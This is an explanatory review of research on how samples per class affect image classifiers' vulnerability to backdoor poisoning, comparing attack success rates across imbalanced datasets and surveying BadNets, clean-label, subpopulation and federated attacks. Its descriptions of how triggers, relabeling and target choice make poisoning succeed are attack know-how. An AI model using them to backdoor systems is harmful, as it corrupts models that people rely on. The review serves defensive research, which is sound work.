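# How the Number of Training Samples per Class Affects Vulnerability to Backdoor Poisoning

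## What is counted and how a backdoor attack is measured

In a backdoor poisoning attack, the attacker adds or alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the model gives an output the attacker chose when a certain pattern, called the trigger, appears in an input. On other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. The trigger can be a small patch in the corner of a photograph, a faint image blended over the whole picture, a slight warp, or a sound. Most of the work discussed here concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. A class may be a kind of object, such as "truck", or, in face or speaker recognition, a single person, called an identity.

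Classes are rarely the same size. A face recogniser may have hundreds of photographs of one employee and five of another. An attacker who wants the system to mistake a stranger for an employee might find it easier to target the one with few photographs, or the one with many. Vulnerability might also be highest at some size in between, which would make its relation to class size non-monotonic, meaning that it does not only rise or only fall as classes get larger.

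The effect of "samples per class" is hard to determine partly because the term can mean at least five different quantities in these experiments, and an experimenter who holds one fixed usually changes the others.

### How a classifier learns, and what the attacker changes

A classifier learns from labelled samples, each an input paired with the name of its class. It is a function with many adjustable parameters, and it gives every class a score and picks the class with the highest. Training adjusts the parameters to lower a loss, a number that is high when the correct label gets a low score. The total loss is a sum with one term per sample. A class with 5,000 samples contributes 5,000 terms and a class with 100 samples contributes 100, so unless someone reweights the terms, training can lower the total loss much more by fitting the large class.

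Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write the poisoned version of this sum in two parts, one over the benign samples and one over the poisoned ones. The victim still uses the usual training procedure and loss. Training fits the poisoned samples along with the benign ones, which it can do by associating the trigger with the attacker's label. Some attackers run the training themselves and can also change the loss function. Guo and colleagues treat the two cases separately, which matters for determining what the data alone can do.

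In a backdoor attack, the target class is the one the model assigns to triggered inputs, and the source class is the true class of an input that the trigger causes the model to misclassify. *BadNets* (2017), an early demonstration on handwritten digits, tested one source and one target at a time, for all 90 ordered pairs of the ten digits. With a single-pixel trigger, even the least successful of the 90 attacks, which aimed to have images of 1 classified as 5, failed on only 0.09% of triggered images. Many later experiments are "all-to-one", meaning that the trigger should make the model assign an image of any class to a single target.

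### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Experimenters test a backdoored model for clean accuracy, the share of ordinary images it labels correctly, and for attack success rate (ASR), the share of images carrying the trigger that it assigns to the target class. Guo and colleagues build the triggered set from every class except the target. If the target is "truck", labeling a triggered picture of a truck as "truck" doesn't show that the trigger worked.

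An attacker wants both numbers high. A backdoor that ruins ordinary performance is easy to notice. In *BadNets*, the error on clean images was at most 0.17% higher than in an untouched network and in some cases slightly lower, so a developer who validates only on clean images cannot detect such an attack.

The routine has changed little since. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) stamps a white 3-by-3-pixel square onto randomly chosen images from non-target classes and relabels them all as class 0. It retrains the model at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, then tests it on the untouched test set and on test images from non-target classes with the square added.

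When classes differ in size, the attack success rate (ASR) can hide differences between them because it is an average over source classes. In a ten-class problem with equally many test images per class, a trigger that always works on eight source classes but only 10% of the time on the ninth still scores 90%. *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by sorting the classes by size into thirds ("many", "medium" and "few") and reporting the ASR separately for each third as target and each third as source.

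ASR can be above zero even without a backdoor. Suppose a clean model misclassifies 8% of a rare class's images as the most common class. If an attacker targets the most common class, those 8% count as successes even though the trigger did nothing. Comparisons of large and small target classes should report this baseline ASR for each, because models trained on imbalanced data do not spread their mistakes evenly across classes.

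Finally, ASR depends on which inputs the trigger is supposed to affect. The supplement to a later version of the same work, *Long-Tailed Backdoor Attack Using Dynamic Data Augmentation Operations* (2026), leaves the Lotus attack out of its main comparison because its trigger works only on certain subsets of one victim class. Its ASR therefore does not measure the same thing as that of an all-to-one attack.

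### Label-changing and clean-label attacks

In a label-changing attack, the attacker adds the trigger to samples from other classes and relabels them as the target class. Guo and colleagues call this a "corrupted-label" attack, and "dirty-label" is also common. Someone inspecting the data may notice the wrong labels, such as a truck labeled "cat".

A clean-label attack avoids that risk. The attacker alters only samples that are already in the target class and leaves their labels correct. The drawback is that the model can learn the label "cat" from the cat in the picture, with little reliance on the trigger. *DHBE* (2023), a paper on erasing backdoors, gets around this by disturbing the object in each poisoned picture, which makes the model depend more on the trigger.

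A clean-label attacker cannot poison more samples than the target class contains. This limit does not apply to a label-changing attacker, who can draw samples from every class except the target.

### Five quantities

The five things that "samples per class" can refer to, or get mixed up with, are these:

- n, the number of clean samples that carry the target label.
- The number of clean samples in each source class. These are the images whose true label the trigger has to override.
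- m, the number of poisoned samples.
- p, the poisoning rate: poisoned samples as a share of the whole training set.
- s, the poison share of the target label: poisoned samples as a share of all samples that carry that label.

The last of them has the formula

s = m / (m + n).

Guo and colleagues define p and s under other names, the "poisoning ratio" and the "class poisoning ratio". The two are easy to confuse, and a line of algebra connects them. Let N be the size of the whole training set and q the share of it that consists of clean target samples. Then m = pN and n = qN, and the N cancels:

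s = p / (p + q).

So at a given poisoning rate, the smaller the target class, the larger the share of samples with its label that are poisoned. A class can be small because the dataset is imbalanced or because it has many classes. In a balanced dataset of ten classes, q is 10%, and a label-changing attack at p = 10% gives s = 50%. With a hundred classes, q is 1%, and the same p gives s of about 91% (own arithmetic). If s drives the success of an attack, the number of classes should matter as well as their relative sizes.

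Papers differ in which quantity they hold fixed. *DHBE* fixes m, the number of poisoned images, at 300 for both label-changing and clean-label attacks. *Wicked Oddities* (2024), a study of clean-label attacks, poisons 10% of the target class in one experiment. CIFAR-10, the standard dataset of small colour images in much of this literature, has 50,000 training images, with 5,000 in each of its ten classes. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 therefore means 5,000 images if the percentage refers to the whole training set, but 500 if it refers to the target class.

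*Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Truong, Jones and colleagues, 2020) is unusually explicit about what its rates measure. Its "poison-rate" is the percentage of the target class's images that are replaced with poisoned samples, and its "effective poisoning rate" is the percentage of the whole training set that is poisoned. The attack copies images from other classes, adds the trigger, and substitutes the copies for clean target images, leaving the originals in place. Every class keeps its original size, so class growth cannot explain any effect on the model, and the poison-rate is exactly s.

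Their flower dataset has five classes, and the listed training portion ranges from 675 sunflower images to 980 dandelion images. At a poison rate of 10%, a sunflower target gets 67 poisoned images and a dandelion target gets 98, for effective rates of 1.7% and 2.5%. With s held fixed, the larger class receives more poison. If dandelions proved easier to attack, a reader could not tell whether the cause was the class size or the 31 extra poisoned images.

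### Long-tailed and step imbalance

The usual measure of how uneven class sizes are is the imbalance ratio (IR), the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. The largest classes are called the head and the smallest are called the tail. In Pang and colleagues' driving example, pedestrians and vehicles have thousands of samples, while strollers and animals have tens.

Experimenters mostly create imbalance by removing images from a balanced dataset. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting poisoned samples, uses the two common types of imbalance, long-tailed and step. In a long-tailed set, class sizes shrink exponentially from the largest class to the smallest. *Dynamic Loss For Robust Learning* (2022) gives the rule as n_i = nμ^i, where n is the size of the largest class, i is the class index and μ is a factor below one. In a step-imbalanced set, all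 the minority classes have the same reduced size; Lin and colleagues typically reduce nine classes out of ten. They leave the test sets unchanged, so rare and common classes count equally in testing.

(Readers who go to the papers should watch the Greek letters. Rho is the imbalance ratio in Lin and colleagues and the poisoning rate in Pang and colleagues. Mu is the shrinking factor in the formula above and the proportion of minority classes in Lin and colleagues.)

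Models learn small classes less well even without an attack. Cao, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Imbalanced Datasets with Label-Distribution-Aware Margin Loss*, prove an upper bound on the test error of each class. Apart from constants and a logarithm, the bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training samples in that class. It also falls as the class's margin grows, where the margin is the distance between its training samples and the decision boundary. Cutting a class from 5,000 samples to 100, with the margin unchanged, raises the bound about sevenfold (own arithmetic). The bound limits the error but doesn't predict it, and Cao and colleagues say it may not be tight. Still, it gives a reason to expect that when an attacker poisons data with uneven class sizes, the model fits some classes well and others poorly.

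### A worked example

One setting that Pang and colleagues use is CIFAR-10 cut to an exponential long tail with an IR of 50. The largest class keeps its 5,000 images, the next has about 3,240, then 2,100, and so on down to 100, for a total of about 14,000. In this example, either a label-changing attacker poisons 10% of the training set, using images from non-target classes, or a clean-label attacker alters half of the target class. Both budgets also come from Pang and colleagues. The table adds the full dataset and a step-imbalanced version (one class of 5,000, nine of 100) for comparison. Its figures are calculated for this report and include no measured results.

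| Training set and target | Clean target samples before the attack | Label-changing, p = 10%: poisoned samples | Label-changing: s | Clean-label, half the class: poisoned samples | Clean-label: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CIFAR-10, any class | 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% | 2,500 | 5% |
| Long tail, largest class | 5,000 | 1,400 | 22% | 2,500 | 18% |
| Long tail, smallest class | 100 | 1,400 | 93% | 50 | 0.4% |
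| Step, largest class | 5,000 | 590 | 11% | 2,500 | 42% |
| Step, smallest class | 100 | 590 | 86% | 50 | 0.8% |

In the two long-tail rows, the label-changing attacker has 1,400 poisoned samples whichever class is the target, but they make up 22% of the samples with the target label when the class is large and 93% when it is small. For the clean-label attacker, that share, s, stays at 50%, while the number of poisoned samples falls from 2,500 to 50. Attacking a small class is therefore a different experiment for each kind of attacker, and results for one do not carry over to the other.

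Drawing the 1,400 samples from all ten classes, including the target, changes s only slightly, to about 24% and 94%. However, a random draw does change the mix of source classes. When the largest class is the target, the second-largest supplies about 500 of the poisoned samples and the smallest about 16, so very few training images of the rarest class carry the trigger. Pang and colleagues identify this as an obstacle to attacking images from tail classes.

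Creating imbalance by deleting images also shrinks the dataset. As the table shows, the long-tailed set has lost 36,000 images and the step set 44,100. DHBE's budget of 300 poisoned images would be 0.6% of the full CIFAR-10 but 2.1% of the long-tailed set. If an experimenter holds m fixed and raises the IR, p also rises, so either change could explain a higher ASR. Lin and colleagues recognize this problem and run their attack both with a fixed number of poisoned samples and with a fixed rate.

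### Three views

These counting distinctions mattered little while researchers worked with balanced data. Guo and colleagues date the first backdoors in deep networks to 2017. Seven years later, Pang and colleagues wrote that existing attacks all focused on balanced datasets, and presented their work as the first study of backdoors in long-tailed image recognition. Lin and colleagues make a similar complaint about defences. Researchers cannot test whether class size matters on a balanced benchmark, because all its classes are the same size. Many experiments also use a single fixed target class, such as class 0 in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* and the last class in the main experiments of *DHBE*. Truong and colleagues tried each class of a mildly uneven flower dataset as the target, but their main comparison gives the average over all classes.

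Three views have since emerged. Pang and colleagues suggest that, in label-changing attacks, small classes are easier targets because a given batch of poisoned samples dominates the samples with the target label. Lin and colleagues hold that large classes are easier targets because a model trained on uneven data is already biased towards the majority, and the trigger only has to strengthen that bias. The third view is that the attacker's choice of class, or of samples within it, matters rather than the sample count. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) notes the effect of class choice in passing, and *Wicked Oddities* studies the choice of samples.

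## The case that classes with few samples are easier to backdoor

The first of these views can be stated more broadly than Pang and colleagues state it. A model gets few examples of a small class, so it learns only loosely what belongs there. An attacker might therefore find it easier to send triggered inputs into a small target class, and to pull the inputs of a small source class away from their true label.

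### What a trigger has to overcome

The last layer of a typical image classifier holds one vector of weights, w_k, for each class k. The earlier layers turn a picture into a vector of features, h, and the score of class k is the product w_k · h, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. Suppose a picture belongs to class y and the attacker wants the answer t. If we simplify and treat the trigger as adding a fixed vector v to the features, the target outscores the true class when

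(w_t − w_y) · v > (w_y − w_t) · h.

The left-hand side is the trigger's push toward the target class. The right-hand side is the true class's lead over the target before the attacker adds the trigger. A small target class could increase the push, and a small source class could reduce the lead.

For the target class t, training moves w_t towards the features of samples labeled t, most strongly for samples the model still misclassifies. In the long-tailed example above, a label-changing attacker adds 1,400 poisoned pictures to a class with 100 clean ones. The poisoned pictures show cats, ships and deer, but the clean pictures of cats, ships and deer keep their own labels, and training on them moves w_t away from the features of those objects. The trigger is what the 1,400 pictures have in common, so w_t ends up pointing largely towards the trigger's features. In a class with 5,000 clean pictures,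 w_t has to fit those as well.

One gap in this argument is that the trigger is just as reliable a sign of the target label in a large class as in a small one, because it appears only in poisoned pictures, all of which have the target label. Class size changes only s, the share of the target class that carries the trigger. A network with enough capacity can learn the trigger alongside the ordinary features, as *BadNets* showed on digits, where the attack almost never failed. We should therefore expect a small target class to matter mainly when the attacker has barely enough poisoned samples. With many poisoned samples, ASR is close to 100% for every class, which leaves little room for a difference.

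In clean-label attacks, a small target class also limits how many samples the attacker can poison. *Wicked Oddities* tests a dataset of 43 unequal classes with 10% poisoning, using four target classes of 1,500, 900, 300 and 150 samples. When the attacker chose samples at random, ASR was 48%, 44%, 2% and 16%, respectively. If the 10% refers to the target class, the attacker poisoned 150 samples in the largest class and 15 in the smallest (own arithmetic), so these figures do not isolate the effect of class size. There was also only one class of each size, so other differences between the classes could have affected the results. Still, the results do not fit well with the claim that small target classes are easier to backdoor.

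Small source classes may be easier to backdoor because they add few terms to the loss. Training therefore gains little from scoring the correct class far above the others on their pictures, and the margin is probably even narrower on new pictures. A trigger with a weak effect is then enough to change the prediction. But as Pang and colleagues point out about random poisoning, few training pictures of a rare class carry the trigger, so its effect may also be weaker on pictures of that class.

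### Minority collapse

A mathematical result makes "weakly represented" precise. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, study a simplified network that keeps only the last layer and replaces everything below it with free variables. The optimiser can therefore set the feature vector of each training sample directly. The average squared length of the feature vectors must stay under one limit, and that of the class vectors under another. These limits stand in for weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights.

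With equal class sizes, the best solution is symmetric, with the same angle between every pair of class vectors. The cosine of that angle is −1/(K − 1) for K classes. For ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees (own arithmetic), the widest that can separate every pair of ten equally long vectors.

Fang and colleagues then make some classes large, with n_A samples each, and the rest small, with n_B samples each. As the ratio R = n_A/n_B grows, the angles between the small classes' vectors shrink. In their numerical solutions, the angles reach zero at a finite value of R, so all the small classes share a single vector, which they call minority collapse. This happens because the large classes supply most of the loss, so the optimiser uses the available directions to separate the large classes from each other. Fang and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker result, that the difference between any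 two small-class vectors tends to zero as R goes to infinity. They leave open whether the vectors become exactly equal at a finite R.

The effect also appears in real networks. Fang and colleagues trained two standard architectures, VGG and ResNet, on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a ten-class set of clothing pictures. They kept three, five or seven classes at full size and cut the rest to 1/R of that size. The angles between the small classes' vectors fell to zero once R was large enough.

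In their second experiment, which bears more directly on sample counts, they fixed the small classes at five images each for CIFAR-10 and six for FashionMNIST, and raised R by adding images only to the large classes. Accuracy on the small classes got worse at R = 1,000, even though they had as many training images as before. So a class can become weakly represented because other classes gain samples, and you couldn't detect this by counting only its own samples.

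Fang and colleagues remark that the problem of collapsed classes would get worse under adversarial perturbations, but they did not test poisoning. The inequality above gives a mixed answer on whether collapse makes a class easier to backdoor. If y and t are both small and have collapsed, then w_t − w_y is zero and so are both sides of the inequality. The true class has no lead, but the trigger cannot raise t's score relative to y's, so the model gives the two classes equal scores with or without it. A clean-label attacker, who leaves the class sizes alone, could not break this tie while the collapse lasts.

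A label-changing attack enlarges the target class because the poisoned samples are added to it. In the long-tailed example, 1,400 extra samples reduce the ratio between the largest class and the target from 50 to about 3 (own arithmetic), so the target may no longer behave as a small class. Its vector can then separate from the others, and the trigger would be the main reason. This could plausibly make the attack easy, but it is an inference from the theory, and Fang and colleagues did not observe it. If y is small and t is large, the collapse result doesn't show whether the attack is easier, because it concerns the angles among small classes, not the lead of a small class over a large one.

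### How much poison a small group needs

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) provides the closest evidence for the idea that poisoned samples can outvote a small group. A subpopulation is a set of similar inputs, such as people of the same age group and ethnicity in a face dataset, or a cluster of similar-looking images in CIFAR-10. The attacker adds samples that resemble the group but carry a wrong label, and aims to make the model misclassify new members of the group. This is not a backdoor attack, because it uses no trigger, and it does not test the effect of class size, because the group is usually only part of a class.

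The measure is target damage:

target damage = error of the poisoned model − error of a clean model,

with both errors taken on unseen members of the group. Jagielski and colleagues set the number of poisoned samples at α times the size of the group, with α at 0.5, 1 or 2, which makes the poisoned samples about a third, a half or two thirds of the group after the attack (own arithmetic).

The CIFAR-10 experiment split the data into 100 clusters. With a large pretrained network and α = 1, average damage over the five worst-hit clusters was 61.6 percentage points, while error on the rest of the data rose by 1.3 points. In UTKFace, a set of face photographs that the model sorts by gender, 29 added samples raised the error on one group by 50 points. These results come from the worst-hit of many groups, so they show what a well-chosen attack can do, not how much damage to expect in a typical small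 group.

Small groups take fewer poisoned samples to attack in absolute terms. Jagielski and colleagues prove a version of this for binary classifiers that make their decisions group by group, as nearest-neighbour methods do. Let n be the size of the dataset and a the share of the data that comes from the smallest group. Then an attack of fewer than 2an samples is enough, with probability at least 1 − exp(−an/2), to make such a learner more likely than not to return a different model. This bound is lower for smaller groups because the attacker needs to outnumber the group. For 25,000 samples and a group that makes up 0.4% of them, the attack takes fewer than 200 poisoned samples (own arithmetic).

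Being cheap to outnumber is not the same as being more fragile, though. When Jagielski and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 50 to 400, they found little significant difference in results. On their 25,000 CIFAR-10 training images, this range would take the average cluster from 500 images down to about 63 (own arithmetic). Because α ties the poison to the size of the group, the comparison holds the poisoned share fixed, and under that condition size seems to have mattered little. Their reported group sizes point the same way:

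| Dataset and model | Mean size, ten most damaged groups | Mean size, five most damaged | Mean size, most damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTKFace, last layer trained | 60.7 | 47.8 | 40.3 |
| UTKFace, all layers trained | 57.3 | 38.1 | 29.0 |
| IMDB film reviews, last layers trained | 158.4 | 171.3 | 207.3 |
| IMDB film reviews, all layers trained | 148.5 | 136.2 | 129.0 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 111.5 | 120.9 | 126.8 |
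| CIFAR-10, large network | 175.6 | 180.9 | 144.0 |
| UCI Adult (income prediction) | 41.1 | 45.1 | 48.3 |

In four of the seven rows, the most damaged group is smaller than the average of the top ten, and in the other three it is larger. The table leaves out the groups that resisted the attack, so it cannot establish a correlation in either direction, but if small groups were much more vulnerable, the table should show some sign of it, and it does not. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) looks for the properties that explain why some groups are more vulnerable than others.

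When Jagielski and colleagues grouped UTKFace pictures by age and ethnicity, the easiest group to attack was people over 60 in the Latino and Middle Eastern category. Their accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, while accuracy for White people aged 30 to 45 fell by 15.2 points. The result also shows how noisy such measurements are. The drop for the worst-hit group was exactly 40 points at all three poisoning rates, which could come from as few as five test pictures with two misclassified. Small classes tend to have small test sets unless the experimenter balances them, and in a small test set one or two pictures can decide the result.

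### Rare inputs are not small classes

*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) is frequently cited for the view that small classes are easier to backdoor. The "tails" are those of the input distribution. Wang and colleagues define an edge case as an input that is unlikely to occur, whatever its label. They study federated learning, where many users train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. The attacker controls a few of these users.

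For their CIFAR-10 experiment, Wang and colleagues collected 245 photographs of Southwest Airlines planes to use as edge cases, which the attacker labels "truck". Rotating the photographs gave them 784 for training and 196 for testing. CIFAR-10 contains no planes in that livery, but the source class (airplane) and the target class (truck) are both full-sized, with 5,000 training pictures each. The attacker doesn't add a trigger to the pictures, because the plane itself causes the wrong answer.

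Even so, Lin and colleagues cite this work and that of Pang and colleagues for the claim that minority classes in long-tailed data are particularly susceptible to poisoning. The CIFAR-10 experiment has no minority class, so it can't support that claim directly.

The study by Wang and colleagues does support a related claim, which the weak-representation account predicts, that correctly labeled examples close to the attacked inputs protect those inputs. The researchers gave some of the edge cases to honest users with the correct label, so that the attacker held 100%, 50% or 10% of them. The attack weakened in all five tasks as the honest share grew, although it was still fairly strong at 50%. They argue that honest training on the same kind of input erases the backdoor.

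In this comparison, dividing a fixed set of pictures takes poison away from the attacker and also adds correct examples, so either change could explain the weaker attack. If the split covered all 784 training pictures, the attacker went from 784 of them to about 78 (own arithmetic). Wang and colleagues' next-word prediction task is closer to a clean test. They spread 40,000 or 72,000 correct sentences over 80,000 users, apparently without reducing the attacker's 100 copies of the false sentence.

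Vulnerability seems to depend on how many correct examples lie near the inputs under attack. A class of 5,000 pictures can have sparsely covered regions, while a class of 100 nearly identical road signs may have none. Small classes probably have more such regions on average, which would make class size a rough proxy for local coverage.

Wang and colleagues and Jagielski and colleagues both found larger networks easier to attack. Wang and colleagues varied the width of one architecture and found the wider version easier to backdoor. Jagielski and colleagues' large and small models also differ in other ways, such as how much of a pretrained network they retrain. These findings fit poorly with the idea that a vulnerable model has failed to learn its rare inputs. A network with spare capacity can fit a handful of unusual samples very well, and if an attacker mislabels them, it fits the wrong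 labels.

### When every class is small

If a shortage of clean samples were enough to make a class vulnerable, few-shot learning should be the easiest setting to backdoor. In few-shot learning, a developer takes a network that has learned general visual features from a large dataset and adapts it to new classes with a handful of labeled pictures, called the support set. A "5-way 5-shot" task has five classes with five pictures each.

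Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, tried seven existing attacks on 5-way 5-shot tasks, poisoning only the support set. Most of the attacks did badly. With a standard method that fine-tunes a final layer, *BadNets* reached an ASR of 36.2% and the best of the seven reached 69.8%, compared with 19.2% for models adapted on clean data. ProtoNet compares each new picture with the support pictures and does no further training. The four attacks that could be applied to it scored between 17.1% and 21.1%, compared with 17.3% on clean data, so they had almost no effect.

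Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to the shortage of data. With few poisoned pictures, the model fits the ordinary features and does not learn the trigger. With more, it learns the trigger but loses accuracy on clean pictures. People who make the weak-representation argument tend to overlook that a model also needs examples to learn a trigger, and that a class with five pictures can include only a few.

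They then designed an attack for this setting, which raised ASR to 89.1% with the fine-tuning method and 60.1% with ProtoNet. Their attacker has the same pretrained network as the victim, uses it to optimise the trigger, and alters every picture in the support set, which is much more than a data poisoner can normally do. The attack reached 77.1% with a single picture per class, so very small classes are not safe from a capable attacker.

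But when Liu and colleagues increased the number of pictures per class from one to 30, ASR rose, levelling off above 15. Among the experiments usually cited for the small-class view, this is the only one that directly varies the number of samples per class. Because the attacker altered every picture, the number of poisoned samples rose with class size, so the trend doesn't show what extra clean samples would do. The experiment is also weak evidence about imbalance, because all five classes grew together, and about networks trained from scratch, because its features were pretrained on plentiful data.

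### Errors that need no trigger

The main objection to the view that small classes are easier to backdoor is the baseline problem from the previous section. ASR also counts inputs that a clean model would misclassify as the target class, so a small class can look vulnerable to backdoors when it is merely hard to recognise.

In a hypothetical example, a clean model assigns 30% of a small class's triggered pictures to the target class, and a poisoned model assigns 60%. For a large class, the figures are 5% and 50%. By ASR alone, the small class is easier to attack, at 60% against 50%. But poisoning added 45 percentage points for the large class and only 30 for the small one, so by that measure the large class is easier to attack. Subtraction is also biased, because a class that starts at 30% can gain at most 70 points. Dividing each gain by the maximum possible gain gives 43% for the small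 class and 47% for the large one, so the two look about equally vulnerable.

Target damage already includes this subtraction, which is a good reason to attribute Jagielski and colleagues' figures to the poison. A backdoored model should be compared with a clean model trained on the same imbalanced data and tested on the same triggered pictures, because a large or heavily blended trigger can hide enough of the object to cause mistakes by itself.

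The objection is stronger when the source class is small than when the target class is small. A clean model seldom chooses a small target class by mistake, so the baseline is usually close to zero and a high ASR reflects the trigger. When the source class is small and the target is large, the baseline can be substantial. Lin and colleagues use this arrangement, relabeling pictures from small classes as the largest class, so their ASR figures cannot be attributed to a backdoor without a clean-model baseline at each imbalance ratio.

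## The case that classes with many samples are easier to backdoor

The best evidence for the opposite view, that large classes are easier to backdoor, also comes from that arrangement, with small source classes and the largest class as the target. People who hold this view can give two separate reasons. One is majority bias, a model's tendency to favour the largest class after training on uneven data. The other is sample variability. A class with many varied samples covers a wide region of feature space, and a model may learn a constant trigger more easily than the varied content. A class can have one without the other, because majority bias depends on the class's size relative to the others, while variability depends on what its samples look like.

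### The head start of the largest class

A classifier trained with the usual loss estimates how probable each class is given the picture, and that probability depends on how common the class was in training. For a target class t and a source class y, Bayes' rule gives

odds of t against y = (how much better the picture fits t than y) × (n_t / n_y),

where n_t and n_y are the numbers of training samples in the two classes. Suppose a picture of a 3 with a faint trigger still fits "3" fifty times better than it fits "0". With equal class sizes, the model answers 3. If the training set has ten times as many zeros as threes, the odds are still 5 to 1 for 3. With 200 times as many zeros, they are 4 to 1 for 0, although the trigger is no stronger than before.

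The head start in score is the natural logarithm of n_t / n_y, which is 2.3 at a ratio of 10 and 5.3 at a ratio of 200. The trigger has to overcome the true class's lead minus this head start. Only the ratio matters, so doubling the size of every class would not change the head start.

Real networks follow this rule loosely. A clear picture may fit its true class a million times better than any other, and then a ratio of 200 does not change the prediction. Majority bias also applies to pictures without a trigger, so it raises the baseline ASR as well as helping the trigger.

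### Nine attacks on uneven MNIST

Lin and colleagues tested the idea by training a small two-layer convolutional network on MNIST, a set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They kept all the images of the digit 0 and removed images of the other nine digits to create long-tailed and step imbalances with ratios of 2, 10, 100 and 200. Then they added the *BadNets* trigger to randomly chosen images of the digits 1 to 9 and relabeled them as 0.

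The first experiments used a fixed number of poisoned images, 45 in the long-tailed sets and 18 in the step sets. The attack success rate (ASR) rose with the imbalance ratio (IR) in both, and passed 95% in the most uneven step set. But 18 images are 0.03% of the balanced training set and 0.3% of the step set at IR 200 (own calculation), so the poisoning rate also rose about tenfold. When both sets were poisoned at 0.3%, ASR was still higher in the IR 200 set than in the balanced set.

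They also tried triggers too weak to work reliably, which makes any difference easier to see. They measured a trigger's strength as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, and kept it below 0.8. The poisoning rate was again 0.3%, with step imbalance.

| Attack | ASR at IR 1 (%) | ASR at IR 10 (%) | ASR at IR 200 (%) | Rise from IR 1 to 200 (points, own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
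| BadNets | 13.8 | 14.5 | 21.8 | 8.0 |
| Blend | 16.3 | 18.8 | 22.9 | 6.6 |
| Trojan | 29.4 | 30.6 | 35.6 | 6.2 |
| SIG | 29.0 | 33.7 | 38.2 | 9.2 |
| ISSBA | 30.2 | 47.6 | 53.3 | 23.1 |
| WaNet | 35.8 | 46.0 | 55.1 | 19.3 |
| Sleeper Agent | 28.6 | 36.9 | 48.6 | 20.0 |
| Adaptive Patch | 20.1 | 26.9 | 33.0 | 12.9 |
| Adaptive Blend | 22.7 | 26.1 | 30.4 | 7.7 |

ASR rises at both steps for all nine attacks, which would be unlikely if imbalance made no difference. The rise ranges from about 6 points for Trojan to 23 for ISSBA, which hides a different faint pattern in each image.

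The tables don't include a baseline for how often the model classifies minority digits as 0 without the trigger. They do report the area under the curve (AUC) on clean data, which is always at least 98.5%. But AUC measures how well a model ranks images for each class, and a model can rank them almost perfectly while still assigning too many to the largest class. The 8-point rise for BadNets is small enough that ordinary misclassification could explain all of it.

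### How much of the rise is ordinary error

In a further set of runs, Lin and colleagues varied the length of the BadNets trigger on MNIST. They used step imbalance and kept p at 0.3% throughout. The entries are ASR in per cent.

| Trigger length | IR 1 | IR 2 | IR 10 | IR 100 | IR 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.3 | 14.8 | 15.4 | 23.0 | 36.0 |
| 2 | 33.7 | 37.8 | 30.5 | 39.6 | 49.2 |
| 3 | 35.6 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 52.1 | 68.0 |
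| 4 | 39.2 | 47.9 | 49.4 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| 6 | 52.3 | 69.6 | 84.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 8 | 90.5 | 90.3 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The baseline at IR 200 is probably no higher than the 36% in the top row, because a faint trigger is unlikely to make a digit *less* likely to be classified as 0. With a trigger of length 4, ASR at IR 200 is 99.5%, so the trigger adds at least 63 points, compared with at most 39 in the balanced set. Ordinary errors on clean digits therefore can't explain the whole difference in ASR between the two sets, at least for triggers of middling strength. At length 8, the attack works almost everywhere and the difference nearly disappears.

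The ceiling depends on separately trained models making similar mistakes, and they may not. At IR 200, BadNets had an ASR of 36.0% with a trigger of length 0.8, but 21.8% in the earlier table, where the trigger was slightly shorter. The model with the higher ASR did worse on clean digits (an AUC of 92.7%, against 98.9%), as one would expect if some of the "successes" were plain mistakes. At trigger length 2, ASR also falls by 7 points between IR 2 and IR 10. All the figures are averages over several runs, but the tables don't show the spread, so differences of that size deserve little weight.

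A strong trigger can also cause mistakes by distorting the picture, and these may become more common with imbalance because a model with a majority bias may assign any distorted picture to its largest class. An experiment on CIFAR-10 provides weak evidence for this. Lin and colleagues added random noise to triggered test images to check an assumption behind their detector. Without noise, ASR was at least 99.7% at every imbalance ratio. With noise of standard deviation 1, it fell to 77.4% for the model trained on balanced data but only to 97.5% at IR 200. The imbalance may have made the backdoor more robust to noise, or the model may have assigned noisy images to the majority class with or without a trigger. Testing the models on noisy images without a trigger would distinguish these explanations. The equivalent check on MNIST is to train a clean model on the same imbalanced data and test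 it on images with the trigger of length 4.

### A large target or scarce sources

Even if the trigger does work better on uneven data, the size of the target class isn't necessarily the reason. In the step sets, the target class, digit 0, has about 6,000 images at every imbalance ratio. Its share of the training set changes only because source classes change in size.

The following figures assume 6,000 images per full digit and p at exactly 0.3% (own arithmetic).

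| IR | Images per minority digit | Training set | Poisoned images | Poisoned share of minority images | s, poison share of the label "0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 60,000 | 180 | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 600 | 11,400 | 34 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 60 | 6,540 | 20 | 3.6% | 0.3% |
| 200 | 30 | 6,270 | 19 | 7.0% | 0.3% |

At IR 200, each minority digit keeps only about 30 images, and the attacker takes roughly two of them, adds the trigger and relabels them as 0. The poisoned images make up about 7% of all minority images, compared with about 0.3% in the balanced set at the same poisoning rate. The model also has few clean images from which to learn what a digit such as 3 looks like. The result may therefore be due to the source classes having few images rather than the target class having many.

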